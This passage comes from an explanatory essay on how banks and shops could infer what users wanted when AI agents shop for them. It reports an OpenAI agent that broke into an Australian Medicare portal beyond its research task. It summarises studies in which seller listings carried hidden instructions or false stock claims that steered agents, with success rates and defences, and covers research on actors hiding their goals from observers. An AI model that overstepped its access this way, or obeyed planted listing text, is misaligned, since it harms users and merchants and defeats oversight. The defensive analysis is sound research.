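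The invented habit of 60% is therefore possible for some agents on some pages and far too strong for others. An observer who used one figure for all of them would often be wrong. A balanced record of purchases would not prove that an agent has no habits, either. Buecheler and colleagues point out that an agent that always buys the first-listed product will buy each of two products half the time if each is listed first equally often. That looks like indifference between the products, although the agent never compared them.

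### Testing the agent thousands of times

Optimists can answer that an agent's habits are open to experiment in a way that a person's are not. Anyone with access to Ana's agent can send it shopping a thousand times and wipe its memory after each trip, which nobody can do with Ana herself. If an observer ran 1,000 test purchases for each of the two wishes, sampling error would leave each percentage uncertain by about three points at most. In the example with the £115 pair listed first, that would place the likelihood ratio between roughly 1.4 and 1.6. The tests would be worth the effort for an agent used by millions of people, far more than any human personal assistant serves.

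Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards where developers or independent evaluators would publish each agent's choice profile, meaning how an option's position, price, ratings and tags affect the agent's choices.

A profile is valid only for the conditions of the test, including the model, its exact version and the prompt. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a bank still using the preview's profile would have corrected in the wrong direction. The prompt includes the provider's standing instructions as well as the user's words. In ACES, telling an agent to ignore position barely helped, but telling it to put price first made it much more sensitive to price. Buecheler and colleagues found that rewording the task without changing its meaning moved some of their price measurements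 by about eight percentage points. They also caution that an audit of one model may not hold for another.

The observer also needs the listings as the agent saw them, including their order, labels, missing details and arrival times. The provider usually has most of this, a shop has only its own listings, and a bank has none of it. The bank could learn the agent's average habits from a public dashboard, but it still wouldn't know which pair came first. In the table above, that leaves the bank at 0.65 with equal priors. The provider could do much better by rerunning the same version of the agent on the same saved pages, with a clear request for each kind of shoe. But the provider would be testing its own product in a dispute that might cost it money, so the bank would want someone independent to repeat the test.

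Calibration can establish that the likelihood ratio is 1.5, but no amount of testing can raise it to 7.4. If the agent would probably have bought the £115 pair whatever Ana wanted, a perfect model of the agent would only let the bank measure how little the purchase reveals. The tests also leave out how people phrase their wishes, which needs evidence from customers. Calibration does answer the sceptics on one point, because an observer need not guess at the agent's habits. But it protects a bank from false confidence more reliably than it shows what Ana wanted.

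### The Medicare portal

Some observers can't test the agent at all. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without a password.

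An outsider with only the server's records would have had three possible explanations. A criminal might have sent the commands. A company might have wanted the data and told its software to take it. Or a company might have asked for ordinary research, and its agent might have broken in without being told to. The commands could be identical in all three cases. The last two differ in the instruction the company gave, and only OpenAI had that instruction.

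Even OpenAI took weeks to notice. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the message the next day and had confirmed the weakness in the server by 15 September. They could check their own system for the weakness, but they depended on the agent's principal to tell them what the principal had wanted.

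*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) cites the prime minister as saying that government officials learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and acknowledges that the company's models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. This account is plausible, and OpenAI had little to gain by reporting a breach it had not committed. But a company that had wanted the data would also describe the break-in as the agent's own doing, so the description alone can't show whether OpenAI wanted it.

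Services Australia also could not have settled the matter by experiment. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so tests on those models would have given the wrong percentages. For the same reason, the case is poor evidence of how often an ordinary shopping agent goes beyond its instructions.

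## What happens when a seller manipulates the agent

An observer can measure an agent's habits by sending it shopping thousands of times, but those tests don't show how it behaves on a page written to mislead it. Sellers write the descriptions that agents read, and they can try different wordings until one works. A seller could then hold a valid mandate for a purchase the user did not want. This is the hardest case for the view that signed instructions can replace inference.

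*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) reports an early test of this, using a shopping agent built on AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under each condition. With honest listings, it never put an irrelevant product first. When one product's description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first all ten times, and six of those rankings clearly went against the user's preferences, such as brand. Separately, a dishonest user got the agent to expose another customer's data in two of ten attempts. The mandates remained valid throughout. Ten runs of one request on one model show that such manipulation is possible, but give only a rough idea of how often it would work.

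### Three things a listing can corrupt

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test in September. They took the sample software that Google publishes for AP2, left it unchanged, and connected it to a wallet with 51 invented customers. The user, the agent and the wallet were all honest, but a seller controlled the text of its own listings. They found that this text could corrupt three parts of a purchase:

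- **The credential lookup.** Before paying, the agent asks the wallet which cards the user has. A manipulated agent also asks about another customer's cards.
- **The signed basket.** The agent adds an item that the shop never displayed, changes a price, or produces a total that doesn't match the items.
- **The choice among displayed products.** The agent recommends a more expensive product at its displayed price, because the listing makes a false claim about stock or about which product has replaced which.

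| What the seller's text corrupted | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Signed basket | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Choice among displayed products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

Both models are small and cheap. The 73.3% figure comes from a later version than the other two figures, and the same false claims worked only 23.3% of the time on the earlier version. The 73.3% figure also counts recommendations, not completed payments.

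The researchers improved the wording of the attacks over three rounds. With the same model throughout, the success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% on the credential lookup, and from 14% to 34% to 56% on the signed basket. The final rates therefore apply to a seller who has practised, which a real seller could do because anyone can send a popular shopping agent to their own listings.

### Instructions and false facts

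The attacks on the lookup and the basket mostly consisted of instructions to the agent. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in a web page, and some have done so with good results. When a listing contained instructions to promote a product, recent Claude Opus models followed them in 3% to 4% of 90 scenarios, while two Grok models followed them in 52% and 59%.

A false claim about stock contains no instruction for a shopping agent to ignore, and the agent has to rely on listings for facts about what is for sale. Louck and colleagues rewrote the promotion as a factual claim and tested it on 27 models from six organisations, and it worked 71.8% of the time. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had followed the original instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on the false claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so this comparison is rough.

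The main test of false claims covered 17 Google models, which accepted the claim between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. Larger and newer models were no safer. Two of Google's Pro models accepted it more than 60% of the time, and the rates for the three generations of Flash-Lite were 23.3%, 73.3% and 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim 41.1% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted it only 1.2% of the time. Otherwise, it declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, checked with the seller whether the cheaper one was available, or suggested a third option.

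A model can therefore resist manipulation, and developers can probably train for this. But that doesn't help a bank much, because the bank usually can't tell which model chose the shoes.

Google's consumer assistant rejected the misleading sentence all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat. But when the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product all 12 times. It never did so when the page lacked the sentence. Sellers' text normally reaches an agent through fetched pages, so a company that tested its filter only by pasting text into the chat would wrongly conclude that its customers were safe.

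### A basket that matches the listing

The false claim about stock matters most for inferring intent because it leaves nothing for a later check to find. Suppose a seller falsely claims that the £70 shoes are no longer available, and Ana's agent buys the £115 pair. The basket contains a pair that the shop displayed, at the price it displayed, and the money goes to the right shop. If the agent had compared both pairs and honestly judged the better one to be worth the money, the signed records would contain exactly the same entries. So

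P(record | £115 pair bought, agent misled) / P(record | £115 pair bought, honest choice) = 1

If the odds that a seller misled the agent were 1 to 9 before the bank checked the signatures, they are still 1 to 9 after it finds them valid. The price may be weak evidence that the seller did so, but the bank already knew the price before it checked.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows the parties to a dispute to use the verified mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The mandates show the final basket, but neither includes the description that persuaded the agent. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AP2's security published in August, makes the more general point that the signatures can leave out the search results, earlier versions of the basket and other material the agent used to build the purchase.

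Ana's own approval may not help either. The test used the agent meant for customers who stay and confirm the basket. If it told her that the cheaper pair was no longer available, she might well approve the £115 pair with a genuine signature.

### Checking each step against what the shop displayed

Louck and colleagues propose a defence that mostly ignores the wording of listings. It ties each step of the purchase to something the parties have already fixed:

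1. The agent can no longer name a customer when it asks the wallet for a card. It gives only the number of the current session, and the wallet works out the customer from the login. The wallet returns a single-use token that works only for that basket and that merchant.
2. When a shop displays products, the agent's software records each product's number, price and currency. The defence accepts a basket only if every line matches this record, the quantity is within the user's request and the total equals the sum of the lines. Tax and delivery can appear as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the user authorised them.
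3. The payment must go to the merchant that displayed the product.
4. Nobody can reuse a mandate or sign a second basket under the same approval.

The token prevents the lookup attack because it leaves nothing for text naming another customer to change. The other checks rejected all seven kinds of corrupted basket in the test, including redirected payments, which can otherwise be hard to spot. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), which documents 33 structural flaws on three platforms, describes a payment that goes to an attacker but still leaves valid signatures and a normal-looking audit trail.

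These checks produced no false alarms, mainly because an honest basket adds up and matches the listing. They haven't yet been tested on the untidy records of real shops. As long as honest baskets do add up and match, a failed check is conclusive evidence that something has corrupted the basket.

The same checks accepted all 68 baskets in which a false claim had steered the agent's choice. This was correct, because those baskets matched the listings.

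### Showing the user the extra cost

When a seller steers the agent's choice, the only visible sign is a higher price. The defence therefore compares the chosen product with the cheapest one that meets the user's stated requirements. If the chosen product costs more and the user has set no budget, the agent must ask the user before buying it.

This rule caught all 68 steered baskets, but it was almost certain to, because every promoted product in the test cost more than the cheapest match. In another 24 honest requests, the more expensive product was the right one. The rule interrupted all 16 users who had stated no budget and none of the eight who had.

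So the rule triggers a question about every steered purchase and every honest premium purchase, as long as there is no budget. The question is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is again 1. The rule can distinguish expensive choices from cheap ones, but not a customer who wants the better shoes from one whose agent was deceived. Any further evidence has to come from the user's answer, and Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a user who automatically approves every prompt gets no protection. The rule also fails to detect a seller who promotes a poor product at the lowest price.

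They also write that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing the protection, but Ana's purchase suggests that it does reduce it. Under the rule, her £120 limit would let her agent buy the £115 pair without asking, even if a seller had misled it. If she had set no limit, the agent would have had to ask her.

### Why comparing the wording failed

Louck and colleagues built a check that compares the user's request with the basket and blocks the purchase if they don't match. It uses two standard language tools, one that scores how similar two texts are in meaning and another that tests whether one text follows from the other.

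The check worked acceptably when the user had named a particular product, because a request for a Nike Pegasus 41 in size 10 closely resembles a basket that contains one. But a request such as "trail shoes under £120" names only a category, so it doesn't closely resemble a full product name with a brand, model and size, even when the product is suitable. A similarity threshold high enough to catch an attack also rejected many legitimate baskets. Even a better similarity score would not settle Ana's case, because the £70 pair and the £115 pair are both trail shoes under £120.

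Scores for similarity in meaning are also poor at detecting price changes. When the researchers tripled the price in a sample basket, the score was still 0.954, where 1 means identical, and they needed a separate numerical check to block the basket. By comparison, a request for shoes and its French translation scored only 0.483.

A scanner that looked for suspicious phrases in listings blocked 12% of a deliberately varied set of legitimate texts. When other language models reworded the attacks, it missed 79% of the instructions to alter a basket and 17% of those aimed at the lookup. Louck and colleagues therefore keep both kinds of text inspection only as a backup.

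### Limits that were empty or too wide

AP2 relies on the user's signed limits to contain the harm from prompt injection because its designers consider prevention "infeasible." They treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. Their guidance on agents that pick malicious products adds one other safeguard, the merchant's signature, which protects the offer from tampering.

The merchant's signature offers little protection when the merchant is the attacker, because it only confirms that the misleading offer came from the merchant. The limits are more useful, but only if someone sets them. The sample agent in the September test, which developers can copy as a starting point, creates both mandates with no limits. AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty, so any basket passes.

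This is less careless than it sounds, because a user who is present approves the final basket instead. But the promised bound on the harm then depends on the user noticing a problem on the approval screen, and the screen shows no problem when the basket matches the listing. Limits also come too late to restrict the credential lookup, which happens before there is a basket or a mandate to check.

AP2's other sample agent, for users who are away, does set a list of permitted payees and a range of amounts. Louck and colleagues did not test that agent with false claims about stock, but applied its two limits to manipulated purchases they had collected from the 27 models.

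| Manipulation | Cases | Result with the limits filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another payee | 634 | All blocked by the list of payees |
| Price raised above the displayed price | 534 | All blocked by a maximum set at the requested price |
| Unrequested item added, total unchanged | 597 | None blocked by the maximum |
| More expensive product promoted | 567 | All blocked by a tight maximum, but not by a generous one |

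AP2's position therefore holds for payees and overcharging. Protection against a manipulated choice of product depends on how close the limit is to what the user wanted to spend. The record of displayed products would reveal the added items.

Even a carefully chosen limit can change before the user signs it. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk. They built their own test system because no complete public version of AP2 was available. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shopping service has an internal agent that should check the draft limits against the user's request, but an update has made it accept exceptions too readily. The seller's terms give a reason for allowing some margin above $50, and the draft mandate ends up with a maximum of $80 and no list of payees. The user accepts the explanation and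 approves the mandate. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, which is within the signed limit.

The harm in this case still has a maximum, but the seller helped to set it. The demonstration requires a badly configured service, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often it would. A fairly simple remedy is to have ordinary code compare the maximum with the user's own figure before anyone signs, and to display the exact amount on the approval screen.

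### Who wrote the claim

The likelihood ratio of 1 applies to the signed record, but an observer with a fuller trace can do better. A marketplace that hosts competing sellers has the text and author of every listing. In October, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) used this information in *Standing, Not Truth* to detect false claims about rival products. Their method checks whether the writer is entitled to make a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Under this principle, sellers may describe their own products but may not announce that a competitor's has been discontinued.

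The researchers tested the idea on agents that choose software packages. The check stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks, disturbed none of 348 honest choices and flagged 0.9% of ordinary pairs of listings. If shoe listings gave the same rates, a flag would be about 110 times as likely with such an attack as without one, enough to raise the probability of an attack from 10% to about 92%. The marketplace would have to act on the flag rather than leave that to the agent. When the researchers only labelled each description with its publisher's name, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases, because the agents repeated the label but still relied on the claim.

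The check doesn't work if one shop sells both pairs of shoes, because a shop is entitled to describe its own stock. It also misses false claims that sellers make about their own products. A bank couldn't use it without the text of the listings.

A seller may be able to manipulate an agent without lying in the listing. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) added a true statement to one of seven listings, saying that the product was free of something that doesn't exist. Invented search results described this nonexistent thing as harmful. Several models then ranked the product higher, apparently to protect the user from the other six. The listing contained no instruction, false claim or mention of a competitor, so neither a scan for instructions nor a check on what each source is allowed to say would flag it.

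The effect was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and mostly absent for GPT-5.4 and the Grok models when the harmful description arrived as a search result. The most affected models were also among the most likely to look up the unfamiliar word. Claude Opus 5 had resisted false claims about stock partly by checking them with the seller, but here the agent received the misleading information by checking.

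## What happens when the agent or its user hides the goal

When a seller steers an agent, the user is one of the victims. But an agent can also hide its user's goal deliberately, and a user can mislead a bank about what they wanted. Most goal-recognition methods assume that the actor ignores the observer, but some planning researchers use these methods in reverse, modeling the observer to find actions that will leave it unsure of the goal. They often describe the aim as privacy, and many users would have innocent reasons for wanting it, such as planning a surprise party.

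### Keeping several goals plausible

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) defines exactly when a plan leaves an observer unsure of the actor's goal. The observer knows the candidate goals and the possible actions, but receives only signals, and several actions can produce the same signal. Once the actor has finished, the observer works out every situation that fits the signals. A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and at least k candidate goals, including the true one, are each achieved in at least one of those situations.

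Suppose Ana's agent buys her brother a birthday present at a department store, then a train ticket so that she can deliver it. Her bank sees a payment to the store and a payment to a railway. She could equally have bought a jacket and a ticket for a day's walking, or a hat and a ticket to a friend's wedding. If the bank is considering only these three goals, the plan is 3-ambiguous, because the payments fit all of them. The store sees the gift wrapping, which fits only the birthday. Nobody was trying to hide anything, so ambiguity alone is not evidence of concealment.

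An observer who suspects concealment might run the actor's planning program with each candidate as the true goal and see which one produces the signals the observer received. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, show that random choices in the planning can defeat this check. Even with unlimited computing power, the observer then has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true goal, provided the goals are independent. This limit also requires the k goals to be equally likely beforehand. If birthdays accounted for 60% of such pairs of payments, Ana's bank could be 60% sure of the birthday rather than 33%.

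Two observers can also draw different conclusions from the same actions. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a truck collects two packages, and one observer can look up which factory each package came from while another cannot. If the truck loads both packages from one factory, the first observer can tell which two it is delivering, but the second cannot. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, extend the idea to robots whose observers each see only part of the route. They plan routes that are clear to some observers and misleading to others. So even if a bank can't make sense of a purchase, the shop or the agent's provider might.

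### The last deceptive point

An actor can permanently hide a goal from an observer who sees only coarse signals, but hiding it from one who sees every move is much harder. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) determines how long an actor can do so. In its example, a convoy takes an important passenger to one of five places while an enemy tries to work out which.

An actor can deceive an observer about its goal in two ways. It can show a false goal by making a decoy look more probable than the real goal. It can also hide the real goal by ensuring that it is never the single most probable one, and a tie with another goal is enough to do this. The last deceptive point is the last place on the route where either form of deception holds. After that point, the real goal is the observer's best guess at every step.

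The observer in their model uses a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's formula. It favours the goal whose remaining distance has fallen most since the start, whatever route the actor took. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. At a point on the road between the goals, x from the real one, the two are equally probable when

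x − a = (c − x) − b, so x = (c + a − b) / 2

If there are several decoys, the radius is the smallest x. At any point closer to the real goal than that, the real goal is the most probable, so deception cannot continue.

For example, a driver in open country is 10 miles from both her destination and a decoy town, and the two towns are 12 miles apart. The radius is (12 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 6 miles. She could drive straight to her destination, drive 8 miles to the midpoint between the towns and then turn toward her destination, or drive to the decoy first.

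| Route | Length | Extra distance | Miles left when her goal becomes the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 10 miles | None | 10 |
| Via the midpoint | 14 miles | 40% | 6 |
| Via the decoy town | 22 miles | 120% | 6 |

On either detour, the observer can tell where she is going for the last six miles. The longer one is better for her because the observer is wrong, rather than undecided, for most of the journey. But as Masters and Sardina point out, a person who saw her drive through the decoy town without stopping would know at once that it wasn't her destination, whereas the formula would give the wrong answer until the midpoint.

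They also measured how much deception lengthened routes on 50 problems using maps from computer games, each with three extra candidate goals. Honest routes had an average length of 215.9. The shortest routes that stayed deceptive right up to the radius averaged 248.7, or 15% more, and routes via a decoy averaged 375.2, or 74% more. An actor can sometimes deceive without lengthening its route at all, by following a stretch that the shortest routes to two goals share.

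Honest actors' goals are often ambiguous at first too. A tenth of the way to the radius, the real goal was not yet the single best guess on 78% of the honest routes. That share fell to 40% halfway there and 12% just before the radius. An observer should therefore give late steps more weight than early ones, whether or not it suspects deception. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 69 people to judge where simulated travellers were going. Deceptive travellers' goals were harder to judge than honest ones', but both also became clearer as the journey went on.

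### When there is only one payment

Buying Ana's shoes took a single payment, so her bank had only one piece of evidence about what she wanted. The driver's goal was a place the observer could see, so she revealed it by arriving. The bank could see that Ana's agent had bought from a shoe shop, but the payment that completed the purchase didn't show whether she wanted a cheap pair or a good one, which is what the bank needed to know.

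Hiding the goal may also require no detour. A customer who plans to deny a purchase later can buy exactly what an honest customer would, at the same price. Any late evidence of her intent must come from what happens after the payment, such as whether she returns the shoes or wears them, and her bank sees little of this.

The theory is more useful for a job with several steps. If an agent books a flight, a room and a hire car, the room booking may rule out most of the trips that were consistent with the flight. But the bank has to approve the flight before it sees the room booking, so the clearest evidence can arrive after the decision.

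### Observers that expect deception

Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer that doesn't expect deception. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and treats the problem as a game. An attacker heads for one of two goals, and after each move a defender permanently commits resources to one of the goals. Both players know how likely each goal was at the start, and the defender knows the attacker may be bluffing.

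The researchers found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Suppose one goal has a prior probability of 60% and the other 40%. An attacker with the less likely goal always takes an ambiguous path, while an attacker with the likelier goal takes it two times in three and otherwise turns off early. The probability that the attacker has the likelier goal and takes the ambiguous path is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as for the less likely goal. A defender who sees the attacker take the ambiguous path therefore faces even odds between the two goals, even if they know the attacker's strategy.

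The defender can respond well by committing resources to the likelier goal only in proportion to the attacker's new progress towards it. An attacker who has that goal then can't do better than going straight to it. Only an attacker with the less likely goal benefits from deception, by passing for the more common kind. A bank would probably find the same thing, since a customer with an ordinary purpose has little to gain by disguising it.

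In one worked example, a defender that expected deception did only slightly better than one that assumed an efficient attacker. Against the same attacker, it placed an average of 11.4 units of resources on the true goal, compared with 11 for the other. The layout mattered a good deal, because from some starting positions the attacker's best choice was the direct route and it gained nothing by deceiving.

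An observer also can't rely on switching to another method of inference. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports simulations in which an observer used inverse reinforcement learning to pick out the real agents from a group that included decoys. Beyond a certain level of deception, every method tested rated the real agent as less likely to be real than at least one decoy.

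### Observers that learn

A deceiver who uses the same trick repeatedly gives the observer a chance to learn it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. They ran 400 journeys and repeated the whole experiment 100 times. In each journey, an agent crossed a grid towards one of five goals. The observer, a neural network trained on honest journeys, saw roughly the first half of the route and guessed the goal. It then received the full route and the true goal, and updated itself.

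Agents with a fixed method of deception did well at first, then lost their advantage as the observer learned their routes. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every journey also fell behind, because it was always responding to the observer's previous state. The most successful agent tried to anticipate how the observer would learn. It kept the observer's estimate of the probability of its true goal lowest throughout, but took slightly longer routes to do so. In a further test, pursuers chased the agents towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught the anticipating agent least often.

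The experiment gave both sides information they would rarely have in a real case, such as a bank trying to detect a deceptive customer. After each journey, the deceiver saw the observer's full prediction, which a bank would not publish, and the observer learned the true goal, which a bank hardly ever does. The closest a bank gets is a customer's complaint, and if the customer is the deceiver, the bank would be learning from false answers. The results support the idea that repetition exposes a fixed deception, but only when the observer can reliably find out the truth afterwards.

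### Observers that intervene

An observer can also act instead of only watching. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes an observer that chooses its own actions to identify an actor's goal as early as possible. But the method assumes the actor is unaware of the observer and doesn't react to it, so it doesn't cover an actor that is hiding its goal.

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to actors that conceal their aims. Thirty participants watched videos of simulated robots and vehicles in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. The participants knew that some of these actors had dangerous goals, such as theft or sabotage, and could flag an actor as suspicious, stop it or declare it safe.

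| Behaviour | Flagged | Stopped | Average steps from the nearest dangerous goal when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 13.8 |
| Direct route to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 14.7 |
| Detours towards other places | 88.4% | 79.1% | 11.6 |
| Keeping a safe goal equally likely | 84.7% | 74.1% | 11.3 |
| Loitering near a dangerous goal | 87.4% | 81.6% | 14.6 |

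Participants flagged actors that hid a dangerous goal by taking detours almost as often as those that went straight for it, but only after an average of 30 steps instead of 16, when the actors were closer to the danger. When an agent is making a card payment, a delay of one step is enough to make the warning useless.

The false alarms are a bigger obstacle for a bank. Participants flagged actors taking deceptive detours 88.4% of the time and safe actors 23% of the time. At these rates, if one actor in 100 were deceptive and the rest were safe, participants would raise about 24 flags, and on average fewer than one would be correct. The participants may have been unusually suspicious, since four of the five behaviours they saw led to danger. They also had a full view of the actors, which a bank doesn't have.

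### When a customer denies a purchase they wanted

Ana could also mislead her bank without hiding anything during the purchase. Suppose she wanted the £115 pair and her agent bought it, but she later says that she didn't want it. Her claim is believable because agents do misread requests. If she had looked at both pairs and clicked "buy" herself, it would have been harder to claim that she meant to get the other one.

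It is hard to know how common such false disputes are, because counting them requires the same inference. A card network can count disputes and how many the shops win, but it can't tell from either number what the customers wanted. A shop may lose to a dishonest customer because it kept poor records, or may not contest a small claim because doing so would cost more than the shoes.

Even without a reliable count, invented figures can show where a mandate helps. Suppose 390 customers tell their banks they never authorised a purchase, and 90 of them are lying. Without further evidence, the probability that any one of them is lying is 23%. Now suppose the banks check for signed mandates. All 90 liars have one, because they did approve the purchase. Of the 300 honest customers, six (2%) have one, perhaps because a thief used their unlocked phone. So 90 of the 96 customers with a valid mandate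 are lying, which raises the probability for any one of them to 94%.

The result depends on how common lying is. If only 10 of the 390 claims were false, about 18 customers would have a valid mandate, and about eight of them would be honest. A bank that treated the signature as proof would turn away about eight fraud victims to catch ten liars. The signature is also weaker evidence if the agent's provider signed on the customer's behalf.

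A mandate is much less useful for detecting lies when the dispute is about preference. If the same 390 customers admitted authorising a purchase of shoes but said they had wanted a cheaper pair within their limit, all of them would have a valid mandate, so the probability of a lie would stay at 23%.

A bank could look at how often each customer complains, much as the learning observer looked at repeated journeys. But an agent that habitually spends up to the limit will lead the same honest customer to complain repeatedly. Three disputes in a few months are therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than they would be if each honest complaint had a separate cause.

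### When the purpose is spread over several tasks

A user with a harmful purpose may divide the work into tasks that each look innocent. A mandate helps little here because the user wanted and approved every task, so they have no need to deny anything. The signatures are genuine and each action complies. The observer needs to know why the user wanted the tasks done, but a mandate records limits on shops, goods and amounts, not reasons.

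Each task alone also fits many ordinary purposes, just as Ana's department store and railway payments fitted three. An observer with records of all the tasks might find that few innocent purposes explain them together, but different companies usually hold the records. Combining them would expose many honest customers' activities, and because harmful purposes are rare, most of the suspicious-looking combinations would probably be harmless.

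## Whether asking the user or redesigning the choices closes the gap

Most of the observers discussed so far could only watch what the agent did. But a bank can ask the customer before it lets a payment through, a shop can change the choices it offers, and an agent can act in ways that make its user's purpose clear. These steps can produce evidence that no payment record contains. They also take time, cost money or reduce privacy, and most of the people they burden will have been happy with their purchase.

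### How often a warning would be right

Suppose that 1 agent purchase in 1,000 is unwanted, and that a bank has a check that catches 90% of the unwanted purchases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they are generous to the bank. Out of 100,000 purchases, the check would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
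| Wanted | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged purchases, or about 4.3%, are unwanted. The flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 45, but only 1 in 1,000 purchases is unwanted to begin with. If 1 in 10 were unwanted, about 83% of the flags would be right. At the current rate, the bank would have to cut the share of wanted purchases it wrongly flags from 2% to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be right.

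A bank that refused every flagged purchase would therefore turn away 22 satisfied customers for each one it protected. It could ask them instead.

### When a question is worth its cost

The earlier test for checking a payment also works for deciding whether to ask the customer a question. The bank should ask when the chance of error times the loss exceeds the burden of asking, which is mostly the customer's time and annoyance. If an unwanted purchase costs the customer £100 and an interruption is as bad for them as losing £1, the bank should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1%.

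| What the bank knows | Chance that the purchase is unwanted | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has run no check | 0.1% | 10p | No |
| The check raised a flag | 4.3% | £4.31 | Yes |
| The check raised no flag | 0.01% | 1p | No |

Asking about all 100,000 purchases would cost £100,000 and prevent at most £10,000 of losses. Asking only about the flagged ones would cost £2,088 and prevent up to £9,000.

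The 1% threshold applies only to a £100 loss. For a £20 loss the threshold is 5%, so even a flag doesn't justify a question. For a £2,000 holiday it is 0.05%, and the bank should ask about every booking it hasn't checked. *Value of Information* (2026) criticises agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, because a level that suits one kind of task fails on another. The penalty for asking also varies. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) increases it for questions that demand a lot of the user or have little justification, so "cheap or good?" would carry a smaller penalty than a page of questions about soles.

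When a job has several steps, the agent also has to decide when to ask. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that seven disliked confirming only at the end, when an early mistake had already spoiled every later step. Confirming every step was tedious too. The researchers built a model that places checks where they minimise the total time spent confirming, finding mistakes and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, these checks cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. People could redo steps in these tasks, but they can't redo a non-refundable flight booking, so an agent that books travel should ask before buying the ticket, even if the model would place the check later.

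Asking can also get round the sceptics' result that some explanations fit the same actions equally well, because an answer is new evidence. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that remember their users' preferences, proves this for a simple case. Let κ be the cost of a question, as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision, and let ε be the probability that the answer is wrong. Always asking is better than any rule for deciding without asking if

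κ + ε < the error rate of the best such rule

Suppose a shop thinks Ana's two possible wishes are equally likely, and the wrong pair would cost her £45 in either case. A £1 question then has a κ of about 0.02. If one answer in ten is wrong (ε = 0.1), the left side is 0.12, well below the 0.5 that the shop gets by guessing. But the theorem takes ε as given, and ε depends on how carefully people answer.

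### How people answer

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

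An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would block, which matters a great deal when dangerous commands are rare.

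These results would change the bank's calculation, because a question prevents a loss only if the customer refuses the unwanted purchase. If customers refused as rarely as the testers did, asking about a flagged purchase would cost £1 and prevent an average of 59p in losses. Asking recovers its cost only if customers refuse at least 23% of the unwanted purchases they are asked about.

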